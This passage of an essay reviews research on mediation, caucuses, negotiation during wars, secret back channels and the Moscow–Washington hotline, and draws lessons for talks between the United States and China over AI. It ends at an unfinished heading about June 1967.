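Kertzer examined this objection in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), using 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to political elites and ordinary members of the public, and 12 waves of opinion surveys covering 43 years. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. Many of the differences in their attitudes exist because elites are a different mix of people, rather than because they know more about foreign policy. This makes it harder to dismiss the Chinese and American survey results just because the respondents were ordinary citizens. It is less relevant to the contests and promises, where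 the stakes may be the important difference.

Governments also decide in groups, and groups don't seem to correct individuals' errors. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), Kertzer and colleagues tested biases that make people more warlike, including valuing a proposal less because the other side made it. Groups were just as prone to these biases as individuals, whether or not they had a leader, and making groups more diverse did not help much.

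*Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), by Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes, gives less reason to hope that talks will change minds. In a large experiment, groups initially rated an adversary as more determined than individuals did, and they revised their assessment less when they received new information. A negotiator who comes home persuaded that the rival is more flexible than she had thought may still have to convince a committee that had already formed its view.

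Experiments also leave out most of what officials have to think about. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues repeated and extended several survey experiments in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (2023), varying how much background they gave, and found that adding contextual detail weakened the effects. Real disputes come with far more context than any survey question, so both the benefits of a friendly message and the harm from imagining a rival's view may be smaller among officials than in the experiments.

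## Mediation between hostile neighbours, parents and employers

Mediators work with people who have real quarrels, unlike the players in the laboratory games. These people include former lovers arguing over money, parents who can't agree on when each will see the children, and unions and employers in a pay dispute. A mediator has to decide whether to keep both sides talking in one room or to meet each side privately, which mediators call a caucus. Comparing caucuses with joint sessions gives some idea of whether people who dislike each other do better apart.

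### Where the claim about intense conflict comes from

In a 1980 review of experiments on third parties, the psychologist Jeffrey Rubin argued that methods third parties use successfully in mild conflicts may fail in intense ones, and may even make them worse. His argument covers anything an outsider might try, including getting the two sides to talk. The idea that talk helps in mild conflicts and does harm in severe ones owes much to Rubin, but it goes further than he did.

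In *Facilitative Mediation in International Disputes*, Spector and Korula (1992) listed tested techniques for mediators, drawn mainly from three earlier reviews, including a 1975 book by Rubin and Bert Brown. They advise that opening a channel of communication does not make agreement more likely unless someone also teaches the parties to use it for fair proposals. They cite Deutsch and Krauss's trucking game experiments for this, so the trucking game and the reviews are partly the same evidence.

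Other advice on the list is hard to combine. A mediator should suggest a cooling-off period once a conflict has intensified, but face-to-face talks tend to succeed sooner than talks conducted only through a mediator. Spector and Korula don't say how hostile people have to be before a mediator should choose a cooling-off period over face-to-face talks.

In a 1992 review of research on negotiation and mediation, Peter Carnevale and Dean Pruitt concluded that forceful mediation helps most when the parties are too hostile to solve the problem themselves, and can get in the way when they are already making progress. Spector and Korula judged in the same year that research on matching tactics to disputes, including Carnevale's own, was still at a formative stage.

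Welton, Pruitt and McGillicuddy (1988) also wrote, in *The Role of Caucusing in Community Mediation*, that joint sessions, where the disputants talk to each other, tend to become unproductive when hostility is high. They cite no study for this and did not test it, but it is a plausible judgement by people who had watched dozens of hearings.

There is also a theoretical argument for using a third party. According to *Third Party Consultation as a Method of Intergroup and International Conflict Resolution*, parties to an intense conflict hesitate to make friendly moves because they fear, often realistically, that the other side will take advantage. Even if both sides try to cooperate, suspicion makes it hard to continue, so they often need a third party to get started. This is persuasive, but it supports bringing in an outsider, not keeping the two sides apart. The paper recommends a method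 in which small groups from both sides study their conflict together, but a 1983 review, *Third Party Consultation as a Method of Intergroup Conflict Resolution*, rated the theory as rudimentary and the research as lacking in rigour.

Thomas Kochan and Harry Katz, who studied labour relations, found that mediation typically succeeds less often when the conflict is more intense. The same is probably true of almost any remedy, and a lower success rate doesn't mean that mediation made those disputes worse.

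### Fifty-one hearings in Buffalo

Welton and colleagues sent two observers to 51 hearings at a dispute settlement centre in Buffalo, New York. They lost the data from two hearings that ran longer than the recording device could store. In a typical case, someone had gone to the city court to take out a warrant against a neighbour, relative, former partner or workmate, and both people had agreed to see a volunteer mediator instead. The disputes were about money, property, visits to children and each other's behaviour.

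The observers sat in a corner and classified each statement as they heard it. A statement was whatever one person said before somebody else spoke, up to 30 seconds. "He cheated me last month" counted as criticism of behaviour, and "He is a cheater" as criticism of character.

Mediators decided whether to hold caucuses. They did so in 32 of the 49 hearings, and always saw both sides. This table shows how often disputants did various things per 100 statements, in the 27 of those 32 hearings with complete data on disputants.

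| What the disputants did | Both sides present | Caucus |
|---|---|---|
| Swore, shouted or hit the table | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Asked a question in a hostile tone | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Criticised the other's behaviour | 11.2 | 14.6 |
| Criticised the other's character | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Praised themselves | 3.2 | 6.7 |
| Gave information | 47.8 | 54.6 |
| Proposed something new | 3.2 | 5.6 |

People in mediation were calmer and came up with more ideas when their opponent was out of the room. Welton and colleagues think this is because the opponent wasn't there to provoke them, see a tentative offer as weakness or hold them to it later. Outbursts and hostile questions fell by about three per 100 statements, but criticism of the absent party, who wasn't there to contradict it, rose by about four. The researchers suspect that much of what people said in private was less than truthful, though they had no way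 to check.

Some of these differences are less impressive than they look. Disputants in a caucus could question only the mediator, so hostile questions were bound to become rarer. Timing may explain part of the fall in swearing, because hearings were usually most heated in their first third and only 13 of them had a caucus that early. The changes in swearing and in criticism of behaviour could also be due to chance, since they narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The changes in new proposals and information were individually significant, but the five measures of problem-solving narrowly missed significance as a group.

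A better argument for caucuses is that people keep giving information in them. In the first third of a hearing, people gave information about as often in joint sessions as in caucuses (58 and 55 times per 100 statements). By the last third, the rate had fallen to 33 in joint sessions but was still 54 in caucuses. Perhaps people give less in joint sessions because both sides have told their stories and are unwilling to reveal what they would settle for. The observers did not record what the information was about, so this remains a guess.

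### What a caucus does to the mediator

Mediators also asked for new ideas more often in private caucuses, about 12 times per 100 statements compared with 7 in joint sessions. The parties therefore made some of the extra proposals because they were asked to.

Mediators also took sides in caucuses. They praised the complainant's position about three times as often as the respondent's, whichever party was in the room. When both parties were present, they praised each side's position equally often. The imbalance could reflect sympathy for someone who claimed to be a victim, or the complainants may simply have had better cases. Another possibility, mentioned by Welton and colleagues, is that a mediator has to lean towards whoever wants change because the status quo usually suits the respondent. They also cite a 1983 study in which mediators tended to recommend solutions that favoured the side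 that had argued most vigorously. Mediators who hear vigorous one-sided stories in private are vulnerable to this.

The best use of a caucus may be to prepare for the next joint session. Fifteen hearings had both kinds of session in their middle and final thirds. In the middle third, mediators made about twice as many new proposals in caucuses as in joint sessions, but in the final third they made nearly three times as many in joint sessions as in caucuses. Apparently they first tried an idea on each side separately, then introduced it with both present once they knew that neither would reject it outright. This pattern is plausible, but the numbers are small and it is not statistically firm.

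None of this evidence tests unsupervised talk between enemies, because a joint session includes a third party and its format restrains people. Garcia (1991), in *Dispute Resolution Without Disputing*, recorded mediation hearings on video and concluded that the way they organise talk rules out techniques people routinely use in ordinary arguments. If joint sessions are heated even under these conditions, two hostile parties would probably do worse on their own, but the Buffalo data cannot show this.

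### Calmer hearings, but no more agreements

*Antecedents and Characteristics of Caucusing in Community Mediation* (Welton, Pruitt and colleagues, 1992) examined 73 cases at two mediation centres. As in the earlier hearings, people in caucuses were less openly hostile, more hostile behind the other side's back, and more flexible. But neither the use of caucuses nor what happened in them was related to whether people reached an agreement or how good it was.

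This null result matters because much of the case for separating people rests on how they behave during the talks. Shouting less and suggesting more are useful only if they improve the outcome, and here they apparently did not.

However, mediators in these cases were more likely to use a caucus when the parties had a history of escalation, were hostile in the hearing and were not working on the problem together. Suppose a mediator hears 100 mild disputes and 100 bitter ones. She keeps the mild disputants together and separates the bitter ones, and 70 disputes in each group settle. Perhaps only 50 of the bitter disputes would have settled if she had kept everyone in one room. In that case the caucuses helped, even though the two groups settled at the same rate.

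The researchers tried to correct for this selection effect by allowing for how difficult each case was at the start, including past escalation and early hostility (Wissler, 2017, *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques*). That makes a large hidden benefit less likely but doesn't rule one out, because an experienced mediator notices things that questionnaires don't measure, and a study of 73 cases could easily miss a moderate effect.

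The same problem can make a tactic look harmful. In an analysis of the Buffalo group's cases, disputes were less likely to settle when mediators pressed people harder to agree. The researchers attributed this to stubborn disputants, who provoked the pressure and also refused to settle.

Random assignment would solve the problem, and the Buffalo group had already used it in real disputes. McGillicuddy, Welton and Pruitt (1987), in *Third-Party Intervention*, randomly assigned disputants to different kinds of intervention, including ordinary mediation and a version in which the mediator would decide the case if the talks failed. They did not randomly assign the use of caucuses.

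Wissler's review of 47 studies for the American Bar Association makes it less likely that the 1992 result was a fluke. Caucuses during mediation had no effect on settlement in construction disputes, custody cases or small civil claims either. The exception was disputes between unions and employers, where two studies found more settlements when mediators met the sides separately as well as together, and a third found this for union negotiators but not for management.

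One plausible reason that labour disputes are different is that the negotiators represent other people. A union official can make an offer privately to a mediator, then tell her members that she conceded nothing until the other side moved. Former couples have less need to do this. Government delegations are more like union officials than former couples, so the labour studies are probably the better guide to talks between states.

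### Tactics in labour disputes

Wissler's summary includes Hiltrop's studies of labour disputes. The first, published in 1985, concerned collective bargaining in Britain. Settlement was more likely when mediators met each side beforehand to explore the issues and the parties' attitudes, when they carried messages between the sides during the talks, and when they helped negotiators deal with the people they represented. A second study, in 1989, again found more settlements when mediators carried messages, and also when they asked negotiators to present a possible agreement to their own side.

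In the 1985 study, by contrast, trying to reduce emotional tension was associated with fewer settlements. Mediators may have tried to calm people down when the talks were already going badly. A less likely explanation is that soothing words irritate experienced negotiators, who may regard anger as part of the job. Other labour studies linked controlling hostility to more settlements, or found this link only for the union side.

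Few studies measured how hostile the parties were and tested whether that changed how well a tactic worked. Lim and Carnevale did so in 1990, using mediators' reports from many kinds of disputes. Mediators who put issues in order of priority and simplified the agenda reported better relations between the parties afterwards, and the link was stronger when hostility was high. This supports the idea that the right method depends on the intensity of the conflict. The bitter disputes called for more structure, which a mediator can provide without separating the parties.

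Mediators may also overestimate how much their tactics matter. For *Mediator Strategies and Qualities and Mediation Effectiveness*, Karim and Pegnetter (1983) sent questionnaires to negotiators in Iowa's 95 teacher bargaining disputes of 1980. Many of the mediators' strategies did not significantly help to settle the dispute, and the two sides responded to mediation differently. State law barred the teachers from striking, so these disputes may have been less harmful than most.

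Private meetings before the joint talks begin have a better record, but only if the mediator uses them to win each side's trust. In a study of family and labour disputes and another of employment disputes, meetings used this way were followed by more settlements and less conflict. When mediators used them to get people to accept a proposal, settlements were no more likely, and in the employment disputes they were less likely. The researchers allowed for how severe the conflict was at the start, but they relied on the mediators' own assessments of the conflict. A mediator who thinks she has won someone's trust may also see less conflict afterwards.

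### Parents who stayed in the same room

Peder Kjøs, Odd Arne Tjersland and Katrina Roen studied 154 custody mediations in Norway and concentrated on the 38 with the highest conflict. Some of these parents talked face to face successfully, which is evidence against the claim that bitter opponents should not do so. In *How to Mediate High-Conflict Cases*, Yates, Shack and colleagues report that successful mediators kept control of the conversation and moved it back and forth between emotions and facts. Unsuccessful mediators tended to avoid the emotions and stick to the facts.

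In one case, a couple were filling in the intake forms for their first session when the mediator asked the father whether he had initiated both the appointment and the separation. He said he had, and the mother then admitted that she did not want to separate at all. The mediator asked her how she felt about it, but when she began to talk about the father's new girlfriend, the mediator interrupted to ask how many children the couple had.

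The mediator's timing seems to have been deliberate, because she followed the same pattern throughout. She raised a painful subject, let one parent take it further, then asked a factual question before the exchange escalated. When the conversation became too dry, she returned to the painful subject. The father wanted to discuss practical arrangements and the mother could not do so until she had dealt with her feelings, so staying on either subject would have excluded one of them.

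The researchers acknowledge that this works only if the parents follow the mediator's lead, so it is hard to say how much the mediator contributed. Parents who let a stranger change the subject may already be easier to reconcile, and a mediator whose questions both parents ignore may turn to the facts because she has nothing else to try. The study also did not compare these sessions with caucuses. It does show that direct conversation between parents in high conflict can succeed when a skilled mediator guides it.

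Other research on emotions in family mediation has had mixed results. Wissler describes a 1994 study by Kressel and colleagues of divorce cases with extremely high conflict. Mediators who investigated the sources of the quarrel got more settlements than those who just pushed for a deal. But two other studies found fewer settlements when mediators spent more time on feelings, although in one of them the agreements reached were more closely tailored to the parties.

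### Whether the agreements lasted

Most of these studies do not follow the parties after mediation ends. Welton and colleagues tried to find out whether people kept the agreements they made at the Buffalo centre, but many refused to complete the questionnaires and were hard to reach months later. An earlier evaluation of the same centre had reported high compliance.

Wissler reports that Pruitt and colleagues later followed up the Buffalo group's cases four to eight months after mediation. Some mediators had concentrated on getting an agreement, while others had tried to help the parties solve future problems themselves. Defendants whose mediator had taken the second approach were more likely to say that relations had improved, but plaintiffs were not. The mediator's approach made no difference to whether people complied or whether new problems arose.

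A 2016 evaluation by Maryland's court administration is less favourable to caucuses. It included small civil claims that went either to mediation or to a settlement conference. The more time people had spent in caucuses, the more likely they were to return to court within a year to have the agreement enforced, and the less able they felt to talk to the other party six months afterwards. The evaluation controlled for people's attitudes and for how far the dispute had escalated, so the result isn't just because the angriest people spent the most time apart. When a go-between assembles a deal, each side may be unsure what the other thinks it has agreed to.

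Parents in the Maryland custody cases had a milder reaction. Those who had spent more time in caucuses thought better of the mediator but were less confident that they could work with the other parent. Time spent in caucuses made no difference to their views six months later, or to whether they filed further motions against each other.

In the high-conflict divorces that Kressel and colleagues studied, fewer cases went back to court when the mediator had explored the causes of the quarrel. That study compared mediators' styles rather than time spent apart, so the evidence against long caucuses comes mainly from the small civil claims, where time in caucuses did not make people more likely to settle and was associated with more trouble afterwards. Such trouble matters more when two parents, or two governments, will have to deal with each other for years than when two strangers are settling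 a debt.

### No court behind the mediator

Most of these mediators handled disputes that could end up in court. The people in Buffalo had usually started by seeking a warrant, and both sides knew what they might face if the talks failed. According to Wissler, in nearly half of the cases in the 1992 study, the mediator could also impose a decision if the parties did not agree. This goes beyond mediation in the strict sense, and it gives the parties an obvious reason to behave well in front of the mediator.

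Mediators between states can use threats, warnings and promises, as Spector and Korula point out, but they cannot enforce an agreement on their own. The Maryland claimants who were unhappy with the other side's behaviour could ask a judge to enforce the deal, whereas a government can usually only complain, retaliate or stop complying itself. An agreement between states therefore depends more on each side's wish to keep it and on their ability to sort out misunderstandings, and long periods in separate rooms seem to help least with these.

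Private statements are also harder to check between rival states than between neighbours. A mediator who hears in a caucus that a neighbour plays music at three in the morning can ask that neighbour about it. If a government tells a mediator that its most advanced AI system is safely contained, the mediator and the rival may both be unable to confirm it.

The mediator's ability to pass on an idea without revealing whose it is should carry over from Buffalo to talks between rival states. Henry Kissinger did this in 1974, when he presented an Israeli proposal for a disengagement line to Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, as an American one. Sadat was willing to accept the line, but not from Israel. The method requires a mediator whom both sides will trust with a secret, and two great powers competing over AI may struggle to find one.

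## Talks and mediation in wars and international crises

Mediators between states tend to get the hardest disputes, because governments can usually settle minor ones themselves. This selection effect, which also complicates the evidence on caucuses, can make mediation look much less effective than it is.

Suppose 200 wars break out, half mild and half bitter. Without a mediator, 60% of the mild wars and 20% of the bitter ones end within a year. A mediator raises either chance by 20 percentage points, but mediators go to 80 of the bitter wars and only 20 of the mild ones.

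| Wars that end within a year | With a mediator | Without a mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Bitter wars | 32 of 80 | 4 of 20 |
| Mild wars | 16 of 20 | 48 of 80 |
| All wars | 48 of 100 | 52 of 100 |

Mediation helped in both kinds of war, and 20 more wars ended within the year than would have ended without it. The bottom row, read alone, makes mediation look useless or slightly harmful.

### Which disputes get a mediator

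In *Negotiation or Mediation?*, Bercovitch and Jackson (2001) collected data on 295 international disputes from 1945 to 1995 that involved fighting, military build-ups or threats of force. In 75 of them, nobody made a formal attempt at talks. In the others, they counted 1,154 attempts at direct negotiation and 1,858 at mediation. Attempts involved a mediator more often in deadlier disputes.

| Deaths in the dispute | Attempts at talks | Share with a mediator |
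|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 | 555 | 45% |
| 501–1,000 | 133 | 49% |
| 1,001–5,000 | 360 | 50% |
| 5,001–10,000 | 155 | 61% |
| More than 10,000 | 1,800 | 70% |

Mediators also took part more often in disputes over ideology, security or ethnic identity (73% of attempts) than in disputes over something concrete, such as access to resources (45%).

These figures count mediation attempts, so a few long wars have a large effect on them. The Yugoslav dispute alone accounts for 190 attempts, but without them the share in the deadliest group would still be about 66%. Length might explain some of the pattern, since longer wars kill more people and give more mediators time to try. Bercovitch and Jackson treat a high death toll as a sign of hostility, which is reasonable but not the same as measuring how much two governments hate each other.

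Mediators can also seem more effective than they are if they choose easier cases. *Democratic Third Parties, Conflict Intensity, and International Mediation* (2021) argues that democratic governments prefer such cases because voters may punish a leader whose mediation fails.

The timing of mediation also makes its effect hard to measure. Ruhe (2015), in *Anticipating mediation with disaggregated conflict dynamics*, found that the recent course of the fighting in low-intensity conflicts was a good predictor of when mediation would begin. If mediators tend to arrive just after a burst of violence, deaths may fall afterwards regardless of the mediation.

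### Carrying messages, proposing terms and applying pressure

A mediator can do more than keep two sides talking. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues, 2006) compared three styles of mediation in international crises between 1918 and 2001. A crisis here is a surge of hostility between states that makes fighting more likely.

In facilitation, the mediator keeps the dialogue going and helps the parties share information. In formulation, she also proposes terms and organises the talks to break a deadlock. In manipulation, she uses rewards and threats to push the parties towards the outcome she favours.

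According to Druckman and Waters's (2006) summary in *Research Digest*, crises with a mediator were more likely than those without one to produce a formal agreement and to subside, and tension fell further afterwards. Of the mediation styles, manipulation was the most effective at producing an agreement and ending the immediate crisis, followed by formulation and then facilitation. Facilitation was the most effective at reducing tension lastingly, while formulation did not reduce it at all.

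Druckman and Waters's explanation is that outside pressure gets people to sign an agreement without showing either side what constraints the other is under. Suppose two governments sign because a great power has threatened to cut off their aid. They have learned what the great power wants but very little about each other, and when the threat lapses they have the same fears as before. A signed agreement may therefore be a poor sign that talks have lowered tension.

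The mediators' styles were not assigned at random, though. Governments that accept a facilitator may already be on better terms, which would make facilitation look more effective than it is. Easier cases are a less plausible explanation for manipulation's advantage in ending crises if great powers mostly apply pressure when a crisis is already dangerous, as they probably do.

Experiments avoid some of the selection problem. In *Mediating International Crises*, Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues (2003) studied historical crises and also ran experiments with human subjects. In the experiments, mediation led to more agreements, shorter crises and more satisfied parties, and a manipulative mediator usually managed the crisis better than one who only facilitated. The evidence that mediation lowers tension in the long run came from the historical crises, where selection is still a problem.

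### Whether the talks deal with the main dispute

*Impeding fatal violence through third-party diplomacy* (Ruhe, 2021) tracks monthly battle deaths in all African conflicts between 1993 and 2007, because people can be killed while diplomats are still negotiating an agreement. On average, deaths fell substantially and stayed lower when mediation dealt with the main issue of the war, but fell only a little and soon rose again when it dealt with something else.

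Ruhe's explanation is that each side judges the other by what it does on the battlefield as well as by what it says in the talks. A mediator can arrange for both to fight less during the talks, as a sign of good faith. But neither side will keep fighting less unless it learns that the other really wants to settle, which it can only learn by discussing what the war is about. Syria's government and rebels agreed to a partial ceasefire after talks in Geneva in February 2016, but deaths fell only briefly.

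The subject of the talks may also be more a sign that fighting will ease than a cause of it. Two sides willing to discuss the main issue may already be tired of fighting, and might have fought less even without a mediator. Ruhe's result is still a useful warning, because talks that avoid the central dispute have a poor record whichever explanation is right.

Beardsley, Cunningham and White (2019), in *Mediation, Peacekeeping, and the Severity of Civil War*, also used monthly figures from Africa and found fewer battle deaths when there was mediation. Larger peacekeeping forces had a similar effect, and the two worked better together.

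Civilians may not benefit in the same way. *Mediation and the Dynamics of Civilian Victimisation in Intrastate Conflicts in Africa* reports that deliberate violence against civilians did not fall after mediation began and, if anything, rose. This may be because armed groups attack civilians to strengthen their position in the talks. The finding doesn't contradict the other two studies, because they count battle deaths, which exclude massacres. Talks can therefore reduce battle deaths without reducing violence against civilians in the same war.

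### Talking while fighting

Most of the evidence from Africa concerns governments fighting rebels. The most detailed data on wars between states come from *Words of War* (Min 2025). Min used more than 350 sources to date the negotiations and battles in 92 wars between 1823 and 2003. He counted it as negotiation whenever official representatives exchanged offers to end the war, directly or through a mediator, whether or not they were sincere.

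By this definition, the warring states negotiated on 17% of the days, in 189 separate periods. About a quarter of these negotiations ended the war. Min also distinguished talks that the warring states sought themselves from talks that happened mainly because outsiders pushed for them.

| | Sought by the warring states | Pushed by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Periods of talks | 113 | 76 |
| Periods that ended the war | 38 (34%) | 11 (14%) |
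| Battles during the talks | 43% fewer | 6% fewer |

Min found 30% fewer battles overall while talks were going on, after allowing for ceasefires and for whether the fighting was already dying down. During talks pushed by outsiders, there were 6% fewer battles, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Min classifies talks by whose idea they were, not by whether there was a mediator. Theodore Roosevelt mediated between Russia and Japan in 1905, but Japanese officials had quietly asked him to offer his help, so Min counts those talks as sought by the warring states. Outside pressure sometimes works too. In 1906, the United States and Mexico pressed Guatemala, El Salvador and Honduras into talks that ended their war the next day.

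States that ask for talks often want to stop fighting already, which could explain both the reduced fighting and the higher success rate. Reluctant states are harder to reconcile, just as the bitter wars in the invented example were harder to settle. Pushing reluctant states into talks might still end a few wars that would otherwise have continued, so the table does not show that outsiders should stay out.

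More worryingly, Min claims that talks can help a state fight. When a BBC interviewer asked Margaret Thatcher during the Falklands War of 1982 why she was not interested in talking to Argentina, she replied that the Argentinians could keep negotiating while it became harder and harder for Britain to use force. In October 2022, Ukraine refused Russia's call for talks and a ceasefire because it feared that Russia would use the time to conscript soldiers and prepare a new offensive. According to Min, Russian sources later confirmed that this was Russia's intention.

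To test whether this happens more generally, Min compared the 60 days before each failed round of talks with the 60 days after. On average, the fighting shifted in favour of the country that had originally been attacked. Battle results also came closer to what the two sides' prewar resources would have predicted. A likely reason is that an attacker starts the war fully prepared, and a pause gives its victim time to mobilise. The shift was largest after the first failed round, when the victim had the most catching up to do.

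Min tested whether this shift would have happened with time anyway by inventing periods of talks at random dates, and he found no such shift after them. That is fairly good evidence that talks affected the fighting, but it doesn't show that anyone was stalling, because two governments that negotiated honestly and failed would have had the same pause.

Whether the shift is harmful depends partly on which side one supports. A pause that saves an invaded country from defeat is not obviously bad, although it may prolong the war. According to UCLA's report of a talk by Min, failed negotiations do tend to prolong wars.

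Some of the failures may also have been only partial. The Korean armistice talks began in July 1951 and broke down twice, once over alleged bombing near the site and once over prisoners of war, before a third period of talks ended the war in July 1953. Min counts the first two periods as failures, but the final agreement came out of two years of bargaining.

Min finds that serious talks are most likely when one side is clearly winning, and less likely in a stalemate. This seems at odds with the trucking game, where talk worked better after a deadlock. This may be because drivers whose trucks blocked each other could see that waiting only lost them money, whereas a general in a stalemate can still hope that the next offensive will succeed.

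Outside pressure to negotiate has grown since the Second World War. Min (2020) found in *Talking While Fighting* that talks became more frequent after 1945 but were a much less reliable sign that the war would end. The extra diplomacy may still have helped, since wars between states have become shorter and less deadly. The median war lasted 220 days and killed 26,700 people from 1900 to 1945, compared with 157 days and 6,000 deaths since then. Neither pattern settles whether the talks helped, because too much else changed over the century.

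### Secret talks

Asking for talks during a war is risky because it can look like weakness to the enemy and to people at home. Leaders often avoid this risk by using a back channel, which is secret communication between the leaders of opposing sides or their representatives. Pruitt (2008), in *Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict*, suggests that very few major conflicts would be settled without one.

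Secrecy helps talks mainly because negotiators have no audience. They can drop speeches about past wrongs, explain which demands are flexible and suggest ideas they may later withdraw. Fewer people also take part, so fewer will veto a concession because it hurts their faction.

In 1993, Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) held secret talks in Norway while other Israeli and Palestinian delegations met publicly in Washington. Jan Egeland, a Norwegian official who helped to organise the secret talks, thought that the delegates in Washington spent almost all their time blaming one another, while those in Norway spent at least 90% of theirs on real negotiation. He was not a neutral judge, but the difference he described is large.

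Secret talks can also survive events that would stop public ones. The Palestinians walked out of the Washington talks after Israel deported 415 Hamas activists in December 1992, and did not return until April. The secret talks in Norway began in January and continued during the walkout. This is perhaps the best argument for back channels when tension is high, because a public delegation usually has to react to each new provocation.

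Some enemies can't meet even in secret. In Northern Ireland, Gerry Adams, the leader of the IRA's political wing, communicated with the British government through a chain of people. He spoke to John Hume, a moderate nationalist politician, who spoke to Irish officials, who spoke to British ones. Krauss and Morsella's comparison with the children's whispering game suggests that such a chain should work badly. Pruitt agrees that messages can become distorted, but thinks a chain may work better than a meeting if each person trusts the next, since Adams and the British prime minister would probably not have believed each other. Leaders can also check a message by a second route. Israel asked Egypt's president to find out whether the PLO's representative in Norway really spoke for its chairman, Yasser Arafat.

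Secret talks can collapse if they are exposed. A journalist revealed another secret link, between British intelligence and Adams's colleague Martin McGuinness, and the two sides had to shut it down in 1993. The peace process continued because other channels were still open. If that link had been the only one, the newspaper story might have ended the process.

A back channel can also fail after it has produced an agreement. Ten months of talks in Norway led to the Oslo Agreement without any public negotiation. The talks left out Hamas and other armed groups and did not resolve the question of Israeli settlers in the West Bank. The Israeli parliament narrowly approved the agreement. Hamas continued its attacks, Israel retaliated, and an Israeli opponent of the agreement assassinated Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin, who had backed it. Heavy fighting eventually resumed.

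In Northern Ireland, by contrast, nine years of secret contacts preceded the final public negotiations. The intermediaries used that time to bring in most of the groups that could have wrecked a deal, including armed ones. The leaders then campaigned for the agreement in a referendum and won. Pruitt concludes that the problem at Oslo was the use of secrecy to reach a quick deal among a few people, rather than secrecy itself.

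Pruitt compares two cases whose outcomes he already knew, and the conflicts differed in many other ways. He also admits that broader talks at Oslo might never have produced an agreement. But he argues convincingly that when a deal collapses, each side accuses the other of bad faith, and many people conclude that they have tried negotiation and it doesn't work, as many Israelis did after Oslo. A secret agreement that leaders can't win support for at home may therefore make the next round of talks harder.

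### How a technology race differs from a war

These studies mostly measure a conflict's intensity by how much fighting there is. Two states at peace may have no battle deaths, even if their interests are sharply opposed and each could do the other enormous harm. The finding that mediators take on the deadliest disputes is therefore weak evidence about what rivals in a technology race should do.

A war also gives both sides a strong reason to stop, because people die every day it continues. In an AI race, each government may believe that continuing is to its advantage, and there are no battles to show who is winning. States and companies keep some of their best work secret, and the next system may change who is ahead, so both rivals can keep believing they will win. On Min's account of war, this kind of uncertainty makes insincere talks more likely.

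Min thinks something similar happens in peacetime. North Korea expressed vague interest in giving up nuclear weapons, repeatedly held talks, and became a nuclear state in the meantime. Its summits with the United States in 2018 and 2019 made no concrete progress on disarmament, but they gave Kim Jong Un the prestige of meeting an American president as an equal.

Stalling may still be less useful in an AI race than in a war. Wartime talks reduce the fighting, which helps the side that needs a rest. Talks about AI safety don't slow the work of any laboratory unless the governments agree to a pause, so a government gains time only if its rival holds back a measure, such as a new export restriction, for the sake of the talks.

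Great powers are also hard to coerce. In 1956, the United States helped to end the Suez crisis by threatening Britain, France and Israel with economic sanctions. Probably no country could do the same to the United States and China today. Their talks will therefore mostly be voluntary, and voluntary talks were the more successful kind in the wars Min studied. A smaller state could still act as a facilitator, and facilitation had the best record of lowering tension.

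The evidence from Africa is less encouraging for talks on AI safety, which usually set aside the main dispute over who will lead. If the same pattern held, these talks would bring a small improvement that soon faded. Narrow talks can still do some good. Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Russia and Ukraine agreed on escape corridors for civilians, and about 125,000 people got out in the first two weeks of the war, despite repeated accusations that Russian forces were attacking people in the corridors.

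There is also some reason to expect narrow talks on AI to achieve more than talks on escape corridors. One side's army creates the danger that a corridor is meant to address and may see an advantage in maintaining that danger, whereas neither government gains from an AI system that escapes its operators.

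## Emergency lines between armed rivals

A crisis line requires less of two governments than any of the talks described so far, since they can use it without conceding anything in the underlying dispute. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set one up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, the U.S. government had needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode a long letter from Khrushchev. Soviet diplomats in Washington also faced delays. They handed their telegrams to a messenger, and *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) quotes Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin's recollection that the embassy could only pray the man would not stop to chat with a girl on the way to the telegraph office.

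The hotline proposal was already five years old. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, trace it to Thomas Schelling, a theorist of bargaining, and Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor. Kennedy and Khrushchev both liked the idea, but negotiations stalled until the missile crisis frightened their governments.

### How the Moscow line worked

The hotline between Washington and Moscow connected teleprinters, not the red telephones shown in films, because the negotiators feared that leaders on the telephone would lose their tempers, decide too quickly or be misunderstood because of a bad interpreter. Each side wrote in its own language and the other side translated.

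The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, required each government to keep its end of the line running continuously and deliver any message promptly to its head of government. Operators therefore received the messages, but only the leader could decide on a reply. A radio circuit took over if the cable failed.

To prove a message was genuine, the two sides used encoding machines that ran on matching tapes. Each government prepared the tapes needed to decode its own messages and gave them to the other's embassy in its capital, and the embassy sent them home. Without the right tape, a forger who tapped into the cable could send only gibberish.

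The operators tested the line every hour, Washington on the even hours and Moscow on the odd ones. Otherwise the two governments used it only to exchange New Year's greetings until 1967, according to The Liberty Incident, a website about an attack on an American ship that year.

The 1963 agreement reserved the line for emergencies and left each leader to decide what counted as one. A second, more specific agreement in 1971 covered accidents with nuclear weapons and warnings of planned missile launches.

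This table shows how long one side waited for the other in several emergencies. Some of the calls went through ordinary channels because no suitable line existed.

| Date | Who made contact, and why | First response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June 1967 | Soviet premier, on the outbreak of war | About an hour |
| 6 June 1967 | Soviet premier, with terms for a ceasefire | About 5 hours |
| 8 June 1967 | US president, about an attack on a US ship | 63 minutes |
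| 10 June 1967 | Soviet premier, with a threat to intervene | 51 minutes |
| April 2001 | US ambassador in Beijing, after an air collision | 12 hours |
| February 2023 | US defence secretary, after shooting down a balloon | Refused |
| 7 May 2025 | Indian army, after air strikes on Pakistan | Rebuffed, according to India |
| 10 May 2025 | Pakistani army, to stop the fighting | Agreed in the same call |

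### Six days in June 1967

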